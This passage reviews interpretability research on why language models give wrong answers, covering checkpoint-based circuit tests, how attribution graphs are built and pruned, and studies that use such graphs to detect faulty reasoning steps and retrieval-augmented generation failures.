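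If Manna and colleagues are right, the model's early successes and its persistent errors both come from a word-frequency heuristic, which favours the grammatical sentence in some contrasts and the ungrammatical one in others. A researcher who studied only the contrasts the model gets right might find the components behind this heuristic and mistake them for knowledge of grammar. Manna and colleagues did not look for circuits, so it remains unclear whether the components that create a wrong preference early in training still sustain it at the end.

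### How checkpoints could test the assumption

Tigges and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues mostly assume that the model solves its task. Li and Subramani and Xu relax this assumption by studying models with very low accuracy, but they do not ask whether a circuit explains wrong answers as well as right ones. A direct test would measure correct agreement and error agreement at each checkpoint while accuracy is rising.

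IOI would be a good task for testing this. Researchers could retrain a small model and save checkpoints more often during the few billion tokens in which it learns the task. At each checkpoint, they could run the circuit found at the end of training, using that checkpoint's weights, and compare its answers with the model's. If the circuit made mostly the same errors as the model, that would suggest the model errs because the final mechanism is still unreliable. If the circuit gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one, something outside the circuit would probably be causing the error.

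A model with 60% accuracy would also make many errors, about 400 per 1,000 prompts. But 60% is not far above chance when there are only two names to choose from, so many of those errors may be close to random. Researchers could focus on errors that recur at neighbouring checkpoints and in several versions of the same sentence, since these are more likely to have a stable cause.

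## What do attribution graphs show when the answer is wrong?

An attribution graph maps how a model's internal features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers build it by tracing back from the token the model produced, so they can make one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Graphs of right and wrong answers differ enough to help predict errors, but there is much less evidence that the graphs can explain why a model gave a particular wrong answer.

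### How researchers build the graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLPs. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder has many more units, called features, but only a few are active on any token, and researchers can often describe what an active feature responds to. They then substitute the transcoder for the MLPs to produce a replacement model.

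The transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, and their errors build up from layer to layer. For the prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term, the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the model, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.

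The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The connection from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s → t) is how strongly each unit of that activity affects the target. The weight is negative if the source suppresses the target. Error terms have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the graph can't explain where they come from.

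Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues make all the weights positive and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix and I the identity matrix, the influence of each node on every other along all possible paths is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes about nine-tenths of them.

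### What the method still assumes

Researchers can build an attribution graph without a corrupted prompt or an answer key, both of which activation patching with the usual margin requires. If a model answers 17 + 25 with 32, the researcher traces the influences on "32", and a feature that favours 32 appears as a cause of that answer rather than as an obstacle to the right one.

A researcher can still use the correct answer to decide which nodes to prune. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which made graphs for lines of code written by Gemma-2 2B, describes keeping the nodes that influence "the correct logit (or a target metric)".

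The method also assumes that the transcoder imitates the model well on the prompt in question. Without error terms, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model 50% of the time. They measured this only on tokens that the model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't show how good the imitation is when the model makes a mistake. Adding the error terms guarantees the same output, but the replacement may still produce it by a different mechanism. When the researchers disturbed the model and the corrected replacement in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over later layers.

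Pruning removes small influences on the assumption that they don't matter. Because the weights are all positive at this stage, pruning is as likely to keep a feature that strongly opposed the answer as one that supported it, which is useful for studying errors. But if an answer won by a margin of only 0.1, the discarded 20% of influence could easily include whatever decided the answer.

Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also don't show why attention heads attended where they did, only what information the heads moved. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option's letter but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph for a wrong answer would likewise not show why the model selected that option. In *Tracing Attention Computation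 Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, and Franco and colleagues explain attention without a replacement model.

Many graphs also assume that the same features stay active after an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this on small Pythia models, using autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer kept in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair of layers, repeating the selection after the intervention reduced the median error in the predicted feature changes from 74% to 12%. But these better predictions made it harder to predict how the model's choice between singular and plural verbs would change.

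### Right and wrong reasoning steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution graphs can reveal errors in a model's reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked step by step through true-or-false expressions, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and school word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

Building the graphs doesn't require the correct answers, but labeling the steps does. A larger model, given the correct final answer, judged whether each step was right. For the true-or-false and arithmetic problems, the researchers also had Llama write out the expression that remained after each step, and a program checked that its value had not changed. They kept a step only if both methods agreed. They also dropped every step after the first error, because a later step can calculate correctly from a wrong number.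 In a check of about 700 steps, human labels matched the larger model's 84.1% of the time, and most disagreements were about steps after a first error.

Zhao and colleagues then summarized each graph as a list of numbers and trained a classifier on them. The numbers included the count of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, how active the features were and in which layers, and how much influence came from error terms. Others described the graph's shape, such as how densely connected it was and how long its paths were.

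The table shows how often the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. The last row gives the best score from ten other methods for each kind of problem.

| Trained on | Tested on true-or-false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
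| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best other method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic. But the classifier's score of 92.5% overstates its practical usefulness, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of those errors, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct steps, so about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

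Two probes scored only about 54% on arithmetic, but they read an average over all the tokens in a step. Sun and colleagues' more successful error detectors read only the equals sign, so the probes' low scores don't show that activations contain less information about errors than graphs do.

A classifier trained on one kind of problem and tested on another usually did worse than the best alternative method, and in two cases did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different patterns of error. The classifiers may also have learned incidental properties of each dataset. Either way, the results are evidence against there being one sign of faulty reasoning that researchers could look for in any graph.

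### Right and wrong answers from retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can still answer wrongly even when the passages contain the information it needs. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in Llama-3 8B Instruct, using three sets of questions that require information from several passages. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct, and the researchers compared graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each set. They combined the features at each token, so their graphs show how tokens influenced one another.

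Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was spread more evenly instead of passing mainly through one token. More of the influence came from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, whereas incorrect answers relied more on early layers. The results were similar for Qwen-3 8B.

Guo and colleagues used six measures of graph structure, but these are not six independent findings. With V nodes and E connections, two of the measures are

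average number of connections per node = 2E / V

density = E / (V(V − 1))

For graphs of the same size, these differ only by a constant factor. Adding connections also tends to change two of the other measures, lengthening the longest path and reducing the share of unconnected groups of three nodes. Much of the contrast could therefore come from a difference in how many connections pruning leaves.

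To look for a cause, Guo and colleagues mixed helpful and unhelpful passages for 667 questions. When the model answered correctly, more influence passed between the words of the question, particularly in the first eight layers. When it answered incorrectly, more influence passed from the question to words in the answer that matched the retrieved text. They suggest that the model had relied on passages that resembled the question before interpreting the question itself.

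They then changed the attention patterns to counteract this. In the early layers, they multiplied attention between question words by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. The gain supports their explanation, but they developed that explanation on the same 667 questions and report no comparison with other attention changes of similar size.

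### Could something simpler explain the differences?

A classifier might succeed by detecting low model confidence, a hard problem, a long text, or a poorly performing transcoder. Any of these could help predict errors without showing how they happen.

Confidence explains little of the result for arithmetic. The probability of the most likely token scored only 61.9% by itself, and the graph classifier still scored 89.6% without information about probabilities or the number of nodes. It scored 90.9% without information about the graph's shape, so it did not need the pattern of connections either. Guo and colleagues' evidence on confidence is weaker because they did not compare their classifier with the probability of the answer. They compared it with asking the model whether its answer was correct, and the classifier was 11.5% more accurate on average.

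Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhao and colleagues' classifier kept its advantage on arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators, but steps within the same expression can also differ in difficulty. The classifier scored 86.0% on arithmetic even when it used a graph from just before the step began. That could mean the mistake was already developing, or only that a hard step was coming next. In the word problems, the judge had to count introductory phrases and simple restatements as correct. The researchers called a region of graphs that contained only correct steps a "zone of computational integrity", but it might consist largely of sentences that involve no calculation.

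Neither study compared right and wrong answers of equal length. The total number of active features was one of the properties that differed between right and wrong steps in Zhao and colleagues' study. Their transcoders keep up to 128 features per token in each of 32 layers, so this total probably depends mostly on how much text came before the step. A wrong step is always the last one kept from its solution, so it has more text before it than the right steps from the same solution. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which analyses graphs of the written reasoning rather than of the network, notes that incorrect reasoning is typically longer. Guo and colleagues kept the amount of retrieved text fixed, but not the length of the answers, and a graph with more tokens can contain longer paths.

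The share of influence that comes from error terms is also ambiguous, because it directly measures only how much the transcoder missed. He et al. treat a high share as a sign that opaque heuristics are driving the computation and that it is likely to fail. But in an example from Ameisen et al., a user asks for malware in scrambled capital letters, and the model correctly refuses even though almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms. Heuristics don't have to be opaque either, since Ameisen et al. identified many of them as features in graphs for addition.

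A better comparison would use two attempts at the same problem, one right and one wrong, whose text is identical up to the first wrong token. This would hold difficulty and length constant. The researcher could also match the attempts by how well the transcoder imitated the model.

### From predicting errors to explaining them

Besides predicting errors, Zhao and colleagues corrected two. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected "−1 − 41 = −42" to "−1 × 41 = −41".

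These interventions show that the features can change the answer, but there are only two examples, and neither includes a control that alters other features. A feature in the last layer also acts almost directly on the output, so suppressing one that promotes "multiply" may make the model choose another operation without showing why the feature was active too early.

It also matters which token the graph is traced from. By default, Zhao and colleagues traced it from the end of the finished step, where the model is predicting what comes after the mistake. This gave the best error detection in arithmetic, but a researcher who wants to explain an error should trace from the first wrong token.

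An attribution graph traced from the wrong answer may highlight influences that don't explain the mistake. Suppose that, when the model answers 17 + 25 with 32, a feature for numbers ending in 2 adds 3.0 to the logits of both 32 and 42. Another feature adds 1.5 to the logit of 32 only, and a third adds 1.0 to the logit of 42 only. The first feature has the largest influence on "32", but it supports the right answer equally. If the researcher traces the difference between the two logits, that feature cancels out, leaving the two that decided the answer. This requires choosing an answer to compare against, which could be the model's second choice instead of the correct one.

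Some errors happen because a feature is not active. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead the model to say it can't answer. Other features suppress these when the model recognizes a name. When the model invents a fact about someone it doesn't know, explaining the error requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a standard graph includes only active features. A second prompt is useful for this kind of error, and the researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

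A convincing explanation should also predict which wrong answer the model will give. Ameisen and colleagues came close to testing this with 36 + 59, which Haiku answers correctly. The graph showed separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but ends as if the model had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but did not reliably predict the new digit.
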